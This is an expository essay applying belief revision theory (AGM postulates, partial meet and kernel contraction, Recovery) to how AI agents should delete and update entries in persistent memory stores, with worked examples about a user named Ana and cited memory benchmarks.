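# Belief base revision as a norm for how AI agents update their memory

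## Stored beliefs, belief sets and belief bases

Belief revision theory is the part of logic and formal epistemology concerned with how a reasoner should add a belief, give one up, or replace one with another. Its answers take the form of postulates, which are conditions that every rational change of a given kind should satisfy. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the theory with people, legal codes and databases in mind. It may also apply to AI agents, many of which keep notes from one session to the next and must handle an old note when a new fact contradicts it.

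### What an agent remembers

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to another. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes it as a stateless engine that maps a prompt to a response, and an agent as such an engine inside a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, in which state accumulates. Part of that state usually sits in a store outside the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) defines agent memory by this separation. The store persists, the agent can write to it, and it affects behaviour only when the agent retrieves text from it and gives that text to the model with the current input.

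Agents have only a few operations for working with their memory. *Agentic Memory* (2026) presents a system called AgeMem, in which the agent can add, update and delete entries, and retrieve those closest in meaning to the matter at hand. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a commercial version, where the store is a directory of files that its model Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete. Anthropic specifies these commands down to the wording of the error messages. For the content of the files, it offers developers a line for the prompt that asks the model to keep them "up-to-date, coherent and organized", and the model has to work out what coherence requires.

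An agent could avoid deciding what to delete by keeping everything, but it may then retrieve outdated statements. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If a store holds both statements, they match the question "which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 facts that had changed in the real world, and ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top results by date mostly corrected the order, but the old statements remained in the results, and one of the two language models tested did worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. If an agent instead overwrites an entry and turns out to have been wrong, it cannot recover the old entry from memory, as *MoM* (2026) points out.

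The new information often does not look like a correction. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests each system with three questions on each of 400 such cases. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right, and four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10%. Stronger models have come out since these tests appeared in spring 2026, and the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was weak even then. But the choice of model does not fully explain the low scores. The paper also describes a prototype, built on GPT-4o-mini, in which each new piece of evidence triggers an explicit decision to keep, retire, replace or mark as unknown the older entries it might affect. Accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%.

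Mistakes in the store matter more when the agent acts on them. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a friend's payment address, sends the money and stores the address. When asked to pay the friend again, it uses the stored address instead of looking it up and sends the money to a stranger. An error can also lead to more errors, because what an agent reads affects what it does and therefore what it writes next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

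Some designers have begun to propose rules for memory updates. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, proposes that an agent accept an update only if its stored facts remain consistent afterwards. This rule is sensible but weak, because it doesn't specify how the agent should restore consistency. Suppose the agent has stored that Ana lives in Seattle and then receives a message that she lives in Boston. It could restore consistency by dropping the old entry, refusing the new one, or emptying the entire store. Belief revision theory is an attempt to specify which of these responses are reasonable.

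### Where the theory came from

Belief revision theory grew out of two lines of work, one in computer science and one in philosophy. In computer science, programs of the 1970s needed procedures for changing a body of stored facts. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979, which recorded the program's reasons for each belief, were especially influential. By 1980 Doyle and London could list about 250 papers on the subject, according to Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*. In philosophy, Isaac Levi posed many of the central problems during the 1970s. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published *On the logic of theory change*, which set out what became the standard model, known by their initials as AGM. It represents beliefs by logically closed sets of sentences. From about 1990 Sven Ove Hansson and others reworked the theory for belief bases, which need not be closed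 and in practice are finite lists.

### Notation and the three operations

Lower-case letters stand for sentences. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔ mean "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". Let s be "Ana lives in Seattle" and w be "Ana is on Pacific time". Then s→w is the conditional "if Ana lives in Seattle, she is on Pacific time", which logicians count as false only when s is true and w is false.

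For any set of sentences B, Cn(B) is the set of everything that follows logically from B. The operator Cn includes ordinary propositional logic and satisfies three conditions. First, B is part of Cn(B). Second, if B is part of a larger set C, then Cn(B) is part of Cn(C), so adding premises never removes a conclusion. This condition is called monotony. Third, Cn(Cn(B)) = Cn(B), so drawing conclusions from the conclusions adds nothing new. A set is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, which is why avoiding contradictions matters so much in the theory.

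A belief set, written K, is a set that contains all its consequences, so K = Cn(K). The theory defines three operations on such a set.

- Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). The result may be inconsistent.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough that p no longer follows, unless p is a logical truth, which follows from anything. It does not assert ¬p. Someone who gives up "Ana lives in Seattle" may simply have no opinion left about where she lives.
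- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent.

The same three operations exist for a belief base B, but expansion only adds the sentence p to the base: B + p = B ∪ {p}. The result is not closed under Cn, because that would turn the base into a belief set.

None of this represents time. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that revision assumes a static world about which the reasoner learns more, whereas an operation called update allows for the world itself to have changed. Revision applies if Ana's record was wrong, and update applies if Ana has moved. Sagan's change of team is plainly a case for update, as are many of the changes an agent's memory has to handle.

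### One closure, two bases

A belief set is an idealization. Whoever believes s is also committed to "Ana lives in Seattle or Ana lives in Lisbon", "Ana lives in Seattle or the moon is made of cheese", and so on, which is why a belief set is normally infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls such sentences "merely derived", meaning that nobody holds them for their own sake and that a reasoner who gives up the belief behind them should give them up too. A belief base B contains only the sentences that the reasoner holds independently. Its other beliefs are in Cn(B) but not in B.

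The difference shows up when something has to go. Take two agents with these bases:

B1 = {s, s→w}

B2 = {s, w}

The first agent learned that Ana lives in Seattle, and it has a general rule linking Seattle to its time zone. The second agent learned her city and time zone separately, perhaps from an address and a calendar setting.

Both believe the same things. B1 contains s and s→w, which together imply w, so everything in B2 follows from B1. B2 contains s and w, and w implies s→w because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so everything in B1 follows from B2. The two bases therefore have the same closure, Cn(B1) = Cn(B2), which we call the belief set K.

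Now both agents find that the address was unreliable and give up s. The first agent needs the largest part of {s, s→w} that does not imply s. It cannot keep s itself. It can keep s→w, which is true of plenty of people who live in Boston and so does not imply s. Hence

B1 ÷ s = {s→w}

and w no longer follows, because s→w would also be true if Ana lived in Boston and kept Boston time. The second agent must drop s too, but w does not imply s (people in Los Angeles are on Pacific time), so w can stay:

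B2 ÷ s = {w}

This seems right in both cases. The first agent's only reason for believing anything about the time zone was the city, which it no longer has. The second agent still has the calendar setting. Neither has come to believe that Ana is *not* on Pacific time.

The outcome depends on the form of the stored rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, about a politician's vote, in which one agent whose base contains p and p↔q learns ¬p and ends up believing ¬q. If the rule about Ana were s↔w instead of s→w, an agent that learned that she does not live in Seattle would conclude that she is not on Pacific time, and would be wrong if she had gone to Portland, Oregon.

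AGM contraction starts from K, which is the same for both agents. Fermé, Herzig and Martinez point out in *On the Logic of Theory Base Change* (2025) that, for a pair of bases like these, AGM contraction gives one result for both, while contracting the bases themselves may give different results. A defender of belief sets can reply that AGM lets a selection mechanism choose which beliefs to save, so two agents with the same K may have different mechanisms, one that favours w and one that favours s→w. This does recover the two outcomes, but the information about where w came from must then be encoded in the mechanism, as a choice among subsets of an infinite set, when the plain list of entries would have supplied it. I think the list is the better choice for anyone building such a system, because the list is what the system has on disk.

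Bases have a further advantage when a store is already inconsistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, whereas there are many inconsistent bases. A store that holds s, ¬s and five hundred notes about other matters is, as a base, still a particular list from which an agent can remove one entry. Its closure contains every sentence and its negation, so an agent working only from the closure cannot tell which five hundred notes to keep.

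### How far a memory store is a base

An agent's store is finite and contains what somebody or something put there, so it looks more like a belief base B than a belief set K. Many designs also record where their contents came from. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes a typical system with two layers, observations and facts. Observations never change once the system has extracted them. The system creates, reinforces or replaces facts, and links each fact to the observations that support it.

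The likeness is weaker than it looks, though, because agents also store their own conclusions. Suppose the first agent works out w from B1 and saves it. Its base is now {s, s→w, w}, and giving up s leaves {s→w, w}. The time zone claim, w, stays in the base with the same standing as if Ana had reported it herself. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in a simulated supply chain in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*. After they had corrected a source fact, agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly with the outdated conclusion still in the store, and 99.6% once it was gone. Base contraction treats every entry as an independent belief, so it cannot detect outdated conclusions by itself. The store must also record which entries are conclusions and what they were derived from.

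A larger difficulty is that entries are written in natural language. The theory assumes that the s in one sentence is the same s as in another. In a text store somebody has to establish this, and Murshed found it hard. Identifying repeated facts by exact name match led to the current version 97.2% of the time when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. With a method based on similar wording, which is closer to what deployed stores use, it fell from 85.9% to 51.3%.

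The text also does not determine a particular Cn. Chao and colleagues give the example of a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The two statements are consistent in propositional logic and conflict only given some knowledge of the world, for instance that people generally live in one city and pay for utilities where they live. Chao and colleagues include this in their definition, under which a new message invalidates an old belief relative to a body of world knowledge. One could add such knowledge to the base as further sentences, but it has exceptions. If the user then says that the apartment is for her daughter, the conclusion that she has left Seattle no longer follows, although nothing has been removed from the store. Cn is monotonic, so adding a sentence to the base can never remove a conclusion. The agent therefore either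 stores a strict rule that is sometimes false or works with a notion of "follows from" that is not the theory's Cn.

The model also combines what it retrieves with beliefs in its weights, and deleting an entry from memory does not remove any matching belief from the weights. The two models that Murshed tested without a memory store still answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly.

### Using the theory as a norm

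Almeida and Casals distinguish normative theories of belief revision, which specify how a rational agent should change its beliefs, from descriptive ones, which model how people or machines do change them. AGM is normative. This is clear on Levi's reading of belief sets, where K contains what someone is *committed* to believing, since people often fall short of their commitments. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) therefore predicts real-world counterexamples to the postulates.

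An objection to a postulate therefore has to describe a case where obeying it would be unreasonable; showing that a memory system breaks it is not enough. Philosophers have found such cases, above all for Recovery, the rule that giving up a belief and adding it back restores all the original beliefs. Even where the postulates are reasonable, full compliance may require too much computation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

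A designer can still use the postulates as a specification by choosing the ones worth having and testing whether the store satisfies them. Before testing, the designer must decide what counts as a sentence in the store and whether to use a fixed list of rules, a database query or another language model to determine what follows from it. A store may pass with one of these methods and fail with another.

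## Removing a stored belief

The delete command of a memory tool removes an entry. Contraction removes a belief, and a belief may rest on several entries, none of which states it. Suppose an agent has collected four notes about Ana from separate sources:

- p: Ana works full time.
- p→q: if Ana works full time, she has dental insurance.
- r: Ana belongs to the union.
- r→q: if Ana belongs to the union, she has dental insurance.

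The base B = {p, p→q, r, r→q} implies q, "Ana has dental insurance", in two ways, once through p and once through r. Then a dentist's receptionist cannot find Ana's insurance on the system. This is not enough evidence to conclude that she has none, but the agent decides to stop relying on q. Since q is not stored as a note, the agent cannot simply delete it. It has to remove at least two of the four notes, and logic does not determine which two.

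There are two standard ways to set out the options for removing a belief. Partial meet contraction begins with the largest sets of entries the agent could keep, while kernel contraction begins with the smallest sets that imply the unwanted sentence.

### Partial meet contraction

A remainder of B with respect to a sentence α is a subset of B that does not imply α but would if any other sentence of B were added. Formally, X is a remainder if X ⊆ B, α ∉ Cn(X), and every larger set Y with X ⊂ Y ⊆ B has α ∈ Cn(Y). The set of all remainders is written B⊥α.

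In the example, p and p→q together imply q, and so do r and r→q. A set that does not imply q must therefore lack at least one member of each pair, and a largest such set lacks exactly one of each. This gives four remainders:

B⊥q = { {p, r}, {p, r→q}, {p→q, r}, {p→q, r→q} }

A selection function γ then picks the remainders that the agent considers best. It must pick at least one if there are any. If there are none, which happens only when α is a logical truth, it returns B itself and nothing changes. The result of the contraction is whatever the selected remainders have in common:

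B ÷ α = ⋂ γ(B⊥α)

If the agent trusts the two facts about Ana more than the two rules about insurance, it selects {p, r} alone, and B ÷ q = {p, r}. Suppose instead that it is sure Ana works full time and doubts the rule about full-time staff, but has no view on whether the union note or the union rule is wrong. It then selects both {p, r} and {p, r→q} and keeps their intersection, {p}. Dropping either r or r→q would have been enough, but the agent drops both because it has no reason to prefer one to the other. An agent with no preferences selects all four remainders, which have no element in common, so it ends up with the empty set.

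Logicians call the operation maxichoice contraction when γ always picks a single remainder, and full meet contraction when γ always picks all of them. Full meet contraction looks drastic here only because all four notes help to imply q. A fifth note u, "Ana's birthday is 3 May", would belong to every remainder, so the agent would keep it whichever remainders γ picks.

Full meet contraction would lose the birthday if it were applied to a belief set. The belief set K = Cn(B ∪ {u}) contains q, so it also contains the derived sentence u→q, "if Ana's birthday is 3 May, she has dental insurance". Together u and u→q imply q, so some remainders of K keep u→q and drop u. Wassermann (2010), in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, gives the example of someone who believes that Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil and that there is no King of France. If they correct the first belief by full meet revision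 of their belief set, they lose the second as well. Maxichoice revision of a belief set has the opposite fault, because the same correction would leave them with a definite opinion on every question, including ones they had never considered. Neither happens with the five notes about Ana, because nobody stored u→q.

### Kernel contraction

An α-kernel is a smallest set of entries that implies α. Formally, X is an α-kernel of B if X ⊆ B, α ∈ Cn(X), and no proper subset of X implies α. The set of all of them is B⊥⊥α. In the example there are two:

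B⊥⊥q = { {p, p→q}, {r, r→q} }

Each kernel is a complete argument for q with no superfluous premise. To stop believing q, the agent has to break every such argument. An incision function σ chooses the entries to remove, under two conditions. It may take entries only from kernels, so σ(B⊥⊥α) ⊆ ⋃(B⊥⊥α), and it must take at least one from every non-empty kernel. The result is what remains:

B ÷ α = B \ σ(B⊥⊥α)

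This always works unless α is a logical truth. If the remaining entries still implied α, some minimal subset of them would imply it too. That subset would be a kernel with no entry removed, which the second condition rules out.

The agent may remove the first member of each kernel, the second, or both, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible results. For example, if it cuts p→q from one kernel and r→q from the other, it keeps {p, r}. If it cuts p→q, r and r→q, it keeps {p}. Partial meet contraction allows fifteen selections from the four remainders, and these selections produce the same nine results. For this base, the two methods differ only in how they present the choice. Kernels are probably easier for a person to work with, since an agent can show its user the two arguments and ask what is wrong with each.

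### The postulates

Sven Ove Hansson showed that a short list of postulates characterizes each construction exactly. *Semantic Constructions for Belief Base Contraction* (Ribeiro 2024) states them as follows for a base B and all sentences α and β, with letters changed to match the ones used here.

- Success: if α ∉ Cn(∅), then α ∉ Cn(B ÷ α).
- Inclusion: B ÷ α ⊆ B.
- Uniformity: if every subset B′ of B implies α if and only if it implies β, then B ÷ α = B ÷ β.
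- Relevance: if β ∈ B and β ∉ B ÷ α, then there is a set B′ such that B ÷ α ⊆ B′ ⊆ B, α ∉ Cn(B′), and α ∈ Cn(B′ ∪ {β}).
- Core-retainment: if β ∈ B and β ∉ B ÷ α, then there is a set B′ such that B′ ⊆ B, α ∉ Cn(B′), and α ∈ Cn(B′ ∪ {β}).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Success, which is that an agent may reasonably refuse to give up some sentences that are not logical truths. For example, a developer might want an agent to refuse to give up a stored instruction to ask before spending money.

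Inclusion forbids adding anything, even the new information that usually leads someone to give up a belief. This is a minor problem, because the agent can store that information, such as the receptionist's failed search, in a separate step. Inclusion causes more trouble for notes in ordinary prose, which often hold several facts. If the agent has stored the single entry p∧u, "Ana works full time and her birthday is 3 May", then contracting by p removes the whole entry, including the birthday. Rewriting the entry as u would be sensible but would break Inclusion, because u was not in the base. A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent write one fact per entry.

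Uniformity ensures that the result does not depend on how someone phrases the request. Suppose the base contains nothing about whether Ana's bicycle is red. Then any subset of the base that implies "Ana has dental insurance or a red bicycle" also implies "Ana has dental insurance", so giving up the first sentence must have the same result as giving up the second. The two sentences are not logically equivalent, so Uniformity is stronger than a rule that covers only equivalent sentences.

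Relevance and Core-retainment both let the agent remove an entry β only if β helped to imply α, meaning that some set B′ of stored entries does not imply α by itself but does once β is added. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) point out in *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* that the only difference is that Relevance also requires B′ to contain every entry the agent kept.

Both conditions protect the birthday note, because u contributes to no argument for q. They also make a separate Vacuity postulate unnecessary. If B does not imply α, no subset of B does either, so no entry has a witness and none may be removed. But neither condition requires the smallest possible loss. Even Relevance allows the empty set as a result for the original four notes. For example, the set {p→q} is a witness for removing p, and the other three entries have similar witnesses.

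Hansson's two representation theorems are these:

1. The partial meet contractions on B are exactly the operations that obey Success, Inclusion, Uniformity and Relevance (1992).
2. The kernel contractions on B are exactly the operations that obey the same list with Core-retainment in place of Relevance (1994).

One part of the first theorem, that partial meet contraction satisfies Relevance, is easy to check. Suppose that the contraction removes β. Then some selected remainder X lacks β. X contains everything that the contraction keeps, since the result is the intersection of the selected remainders. X is also a maximal subset of the belief base that does not imply α, so X ∪ {β} does imply α. X therefore meets the conditions in Relevance.

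In *Multiple Kernel Contraction*, Fermé, Saez and Sanz (2003) conclude from the two theorems that every partial meet contraction on a base is also a kernel contraction, because Core-retainment is weaker than Relevance.

The theorems are useful for testing because they hold however a memory system is implemented. If the system satisfies the first four conditions for every sentence, it behaves as if it were selecting remainders. A tester needs only the store before and after each deletion and a way to determine whether a sentence follows from others.

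That last requirement can be met without classical logic. Wassermann gives a version of the first theorem for any inference operation that is monotonic and compact, where compact means that whatever follows from a set follows from some finite part of it. The contraction and the postulates must use the same operation, and the meaning of the postulates depends on it. For example, a checker that only applies stored if–then rules to stored facts does not detect that p→q and ¬p→q together imply q, so a contraction by q could leave both in the store and still satisfy Success under that checker. A language model's judgement of what follows is not monotonic, so the theorem does not apply to it.

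### Where the constructions differ

In the insurance example the two kernels had no member in common. The constructions come apart when kernels overlap. Let p be "Ana is coming to dinner" and q "Ben is coming to dinner", and suppose that three people have told the agent three things:

B = {p, p∨q, p↔q}

The second entry says that at least one of them is coming, and the third that they will come together or not at all. The agent now has reason to doubt that both are coming, so it contracts by p∧q. There are two kernels:

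B⊥⊥(p∧q) = { {p, p↔q}, {p∨q, p↔q} }

There are also two remainders. Removing p↔q breaks both kernels at once and leaves {p, p∨q}. Keeping p↔q means giving up both of the other entries, since either of them would complete an argument for p∧q. Hence

B⊥(p∧q) = { {p, p∨q}, {p↔q} }

Partial meet contraction can return either remainder, or their intersection, which is empty. Kernel contraction can return those three sets and two more.

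| Entries left | Core-retainment | Relative closure | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, p∨q} | yes | yes | yes |
| {p↔q} | yes | yes | yes |
| ∅ | yes | yes | yes |
| {p∨q} | yes | yes | no |
| {p} | yes | no | no |

The incision produces {p} by removing p↔q from the first kernel and both p↔q and p∨q from the second. Core-retainment allows the removal of p∨q because adding it to {p↔q} would yield p∧q. Relevance forbids the removal because it requires the set to which p∨q is added to contain the surviving entry p. The only two candidates are {p}, which does not imply p∧q even after p∨q is added, and {p, p↔q}, which already implies p∧q. Therefore, no partial meet contraction can return {p}.

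The agent did not need to delete p∨q, since it was also deleting p↔q. The deletion has no immediate effect on what the agent believes, because p implies p∨q, but it matters if Ana's plans later become uncertain and the agent gives up p. If the agent had kept {p, p∨q}, it would still believe that at least one guest is coming. Having kept only {p}, it has nothing left in its belief base, although nobody cast doubt on what the second person said.

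Relative closure, the middle condition in the table, rules out this kind of loss. It requires that B ∩ Cn(B ÷ α) ⊆ B ÷ α, which means that the agent keeps any stored entry that still follows from the entries it retains. Oveisi and colleagues prove that the loss can occur only in a base with some redundancy, where one entry follows from others. Agent memories contain a lot of redundancy, because people repeat themselves and agents save conclusions alongside the premises, so the case matters in practice.

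Hansson called a kernel contraction smooth if it satisfies relative closure. Smooth contractions still allow one needless deletion in the table, the one that leaves {p∨q}. To keep p∨q, the agent has to drop p↔q, but it could then safely have kept p. Instead it loses p entirely, since p does not follow from p∨q. On belief sets, smooth kernel contractions also satisfy Relevance. *Kernel Contraction and the Order of Relevance* (Ribeiro 2022) restores this connection for bases by putting further constraints on the incision, including a principle of "symmetry of removal".

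A cruder repair is for the agent to go through the removed entries one at a time after the incision and put each back unless α would then follow. Starting from {p}, it restores p∨q. Starting from {p∨q}, it restores p. The outcome is always a remainder, so Relevance holds. The drawback is that the agent can no longer suspend judgement between two equally doubtful notes, because the repair always puts one of them back. This seems acceptable for most agent memories, provided that the order of restoring reflects a sensible ranking of the notes, a problem for a later section.

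### Deleting only the matching entry

The simplest deletion rule is to remove the entry that states α. This is a good contraction when the remaining entries do not imply α. In that case, B \ {α} is the only remainder and {α} is the only kernel, so partial meet and kernel contraction give the same result.

When other entries do imply α, deleting only α violates Success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the base is {p, p∧q, p∨q, p↔q} and the agent gives up p. Deleting p alone is not enough, because p∧q implies it. Deleting p∧q as well is still not enough, because p∨q and p↔q together imply p. The only remainders are {p∨q} and {p↔q}, so a contraction has to remove at least three of the four entries.

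Similarly, suppose the agent with the notes about insurance had saved q as a fifth entry, and Ana asks it to forget that she has dental insurance. The agent deletes the entry and confirms the deletion. In the next session, the model reads that Ana works full time and that full-time staff have dental insurance, and it again infers that she has dental insurance. The deletion changed the file but not what the agent believes. It also violates Relevance, because the agent removed an entry that still follows from the rest.

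Simple deletion can also depend on wording. If the entry reads "Ana and Ben are coming" and the request is to forget that Ben and Ana are coming, a search for an exact match finds nothing to delete. Searching by meaning helps with this problem but not with Success, because entries that together imply a belief need not resemble it. A later section examines the deletion rule of Kumiho, a memory system whose designers claim it satisfies the postulates.

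### Removing several beliefs together

A request to forget often covers more than one sentence. Fermé and colleagues extend kernel contraction to such requests in two ways. Package contraction ensures that none of the listed sentences follows from the remaining beliefs, while choice contraction ensures only that at least one of them does not. A user who asks an agent to forget her working hours and her insurance presumably wants package contraction.

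An agent that handles a package by contracting one sentence at a time may lose too much. For example, an agent with the earlier base B = {p, p→q, r, r→q} may need to give up both p and q. If it starts with q, it might remove the two rules and keep {p, r}. Giving up p then leaves {r}. Each step satisfies Relevance, but the agent has lost p→q unnecessarily, because that rule can't yield q once p is gone.

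In package contraction, the agent avoids this by finding the smallest sets that imply any listed sentence. Here they are {p} and {r, r→q}. The set {p, p→q} does not count, because {p} alone implies one of the listed sentences. The agent must therefore remove p and at least one of r and r→q, and it must keep p→q. It can keep {p→q, r}, for instance. The order of the requests no longer matters, because the agent removes all the listed sentences in one operation.

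### Computational cost

All these constructions require the agent to check repeatedly whether a set of entries implies α. Even in propositional logic, each check is co-NP-complete, and the total amount of computation depends heavily on how the agent chooses among the remainders.

Finding one remainder takes a single entailment check per entry. The agent starts with an empty list and goes through the base in a fixed order, adding each entry unless the list would then imply α. With the four notes in the order p, p→q, r, r→q, it accepts p, rejects p→q, accepts r and rejects r→q, which leaves {p, r}. If the rules come first, it accepts both and then rejects both facts. The result is a maxichoice contraction, so it satisfies Success, Inclusion and Relevance. It also satisfies Uniformity if the order does not depend on α, because α then affects the result only through which sets imply it.

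To find one kernel, the agent starts with the whole base and discards each entry in turn if the rest still implies α. In the example, it can discard p and then p→q, because r and r→q still imply q. It needs both remaining entries, so the first kernel is {r, r→q}. To find the others, it removes one member of this kernel from the base and searches again. Without r, the search finds {p, p→q}. Without r and p, q no longer follows, so that branch ends. The agent then tries the other members in the same way. This procedure, the hitting-set tree, comes from automated fault diagnosis, where the kernels are sets of components that cannot all be working. Removing all the entries dropped along any finished branch breaks every kernel.

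The difficulty is that a base can have a very large number of kernels or remainders. If the insurance example had twenty separate facts, each with its own rule leading to q, the base would have 40 entries and 20 kernels but 2²⁰ remainders, or about a million, since each remainder drops one member of each pair. The reverse happens when a store records each of twenty unrelated facts twice, in different words, and the agent gives up the conjunction of all twenty. There are then about a million kernels, because an argument for the conjunction can use either copy of each fact, but only 20 remainders, each lacking both copies of one fact. An algorithm that lists every kernel would be much slower on the second base than on the first.

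Full meet contraction is the most cautious policy because it drops every entry that might be at fault. It doesn't require choosing between remainders, but in theory it is the hardest policy to carry out exactly. It keeps an entry only if the entry belongs to no kernel. To show that an entry does belong to one, the agent has to find a suitable subset among exponentially many and then check what that subset implies. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that most complexity theorists believe is harder than co-NP.

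An agent can try to save computation by searching only the part of the store that bears on α. Wassermann describes a precise version, in which the relevant compartment consists of the entries that take part in proving or refuting α, but computing this compartment is at least as hard as the contraction itself. A faster approach links entries by a simpler relation, such as sharing a variable, and searches outwards from α. If the base is consistent, an entry with no chain of shared variables leading to α belongs to no kernel, so the agent can safely ignore it.

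Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to implement in real agents. They also point to approximate algorithms and to anytime algorithms, which can stop early with a usable answer, but they consider it poorly understood how such approximations affect the theory's guarantees. The effect is clear for the two simple procedures above. If the agent stops building a remainder early, its list so far does not imply α but may lack harmless entries, so Success holds and Relevance may fail. If it stops looking for kernels early, any kernel it missed may remain intact, in which case the base still implies α.

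An agent that retrieves notes by similarity of meaning is in effect running the second kind of search with an unreliable stopping rule. If it is asked to remove "Ana has dental insurance" (q), it may well retrieve the note about full-time work (p) and both rules, which mention insurance, but miss "Ana belongs to the union" (r). The three retrieved notes contain only one kernel, {p, p→q}. The agent removes p, checks that the retrieved notes no longer imply q, and reports success, but the full store still implies q through r and r→q.

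## Recovery and the return of withdrawn beliefs

An agent that gives up a belief sometimes finds out later that it was true. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, give the example of someone who believes they have their latchkey, feels in the usual pocket and doesn't find it. They stop believing that they have the key, without concluding that they don't. Half a second later they find it. They should then believe everything they believed at the start, including whatever depended on the key, such as that they can get into the house. The AGM theory has a postulate to this effect for belief sets:

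Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ α) + α

Recovery is one of the six basic AGM postulates for contraction, and the one philosophers dispute most. The others are Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Closure (the result is logically closed) and Extensionality (contracting by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result).

### Why belief sets satisfy Recovery

Hansson's best-known counterexample is about Cleopatra. Someone reads in a book that she had a son (s) and a daughter (d), and so also believes that she had a child (c, meaning s∨d). A knowledgeable friend tells them that the book is a historical novel, and they give up c. They then learn from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, and they add c. It seems reasonable for them to believe c without believing s or d again, since the source did not mention a son or a daughter.

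Recovery rules this out. The reader's original belief set K contains s, so it also contains c→s, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from s. By Recovery, s must follow from K ÷ c together with c, so c→s must follow from K ÷ c alone. Since K ÷ c is logically closed, it contains c→s. The reader therefore has to keep this conditional after losing s, their only reason for it, and must believe s again as soon as they add c.

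Removing c from a belief set never requires removing c→s, because the conditional never helps to imply c. Suppose a set X together with c→s implies c. Then X alone implies (c→s)→c, which is true only if c is true, because a false c would make c→s true and (c→s)→c false. So X alone already implies c. Every remainder of K with respect to c therefore contains c→s, and so does the intersection of any remainders the agent selects.

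Hansson (1991), in *Belief contraction without recovery*, replaced Recovery with Core-retainment, which looks much weaker, and was surprised to find that Recovery still held for belief sets. The same argument explains this result, because c→s never helps to imply c, so Core-retainment requires a belief set to keep it. Hansson concluded that reasonable contraction without Recovery does not seem possible for logically closed sets.

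The reader also has to keep c→d, for the same reason. Together the two conditionals are equivalent to s↔d, so after learning that the book is a novel, the reader must still believe that Cleopatra had a son if and only if she had a daughter, a claim that was not even in the novel.

### Recovery on a belief base

Now suppose that the reader has a belief base with two entries, B = {s, d}. Each entry implies s∨d by itself, so the reader has to remove both:

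B ÷ (s∨d) = ∅

Adding the report from the reliable source gives {s∨d}, which implies neither s nor d, so Recovery fails. The reader believes exactly what the source reported. Core-retainment does not protect the conditional c→s because it was never an entry in B. It followed from B only because s did, so it is lost when s is removed.

Belief bases still give the right result in the latchkey example. The base contains k ("I have my key") and k→h, where h is "I can get into the house". Contracting the base by k leaves {k→h}, and adding k back restores the original base, so h follows again.

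Whether the agent recovers its old beliefs about Ana's dental insurance depends on which notes it kept. Its base was {p, p→q, r, r→q}, where p and r are facts about Ana's job and union membership, and it gave up q, "Ana has dental insurance". If it kept the two facts and adds q back when the receptionist finds the insurance, the base becomes {p, r, q}. Both rules follow from q, so the agent regains all its old beliefs, but it will lose the rules if it gives up q again. If it had kept the two rules instead, its base would now be {p→q, r→q, q}, from which neither fact about Ana follows. In general, adding a withdrawn belief α back restores a lost entry if and only if α and the current entries together imply it.

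This seems to be the right amount of recovery for an agent's memory. The designers of Kumiho, a memory system discussed in a later section, also reject the postulate.

### Whether the counterexamples count

In the Cleopatra case, the agent adds back the same sentence it gave up. Another of Hansson's examples shows that Recovery also affects what an agent may conclude when it learns something else. Someone believes that a number is divisible by 6 and therefore by 2. New information makes them give up the belief that it is divisible by 2, so they must also give up the belief that it is divisible by 6. Then they learn that the number is divisible by 8. By Recovery they have kept "if it is divisible by 2, it is divisible by 6". Since 8 is a multiple of 2, they must conclude that the number is divisible by 6, and hence by 24. An AI agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it had wrongly stored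 that Ana is allergic to peanuts, and then gave up the belief that she has any food allergy. If it later learned that she is allergic to milk, Recovery would make it believe in the peanut allergy again.

Reinhard Niederée found stranger consequences, which Fermé and Hansson also report. Suppose K contains p, "Ana lives in Seattle", and let q be any sentence, such as "Ben owns a dog". If the agent gives up p∨q, Recovery makes it keep (p∨q)→p, which is equivalent to q→p. If it then learns that Ben owns a dog, it must conclude that Ana lives in Seattle. If it learns instead that Ana does not live in Seattle, it must conclude that Ben does not own a dog.

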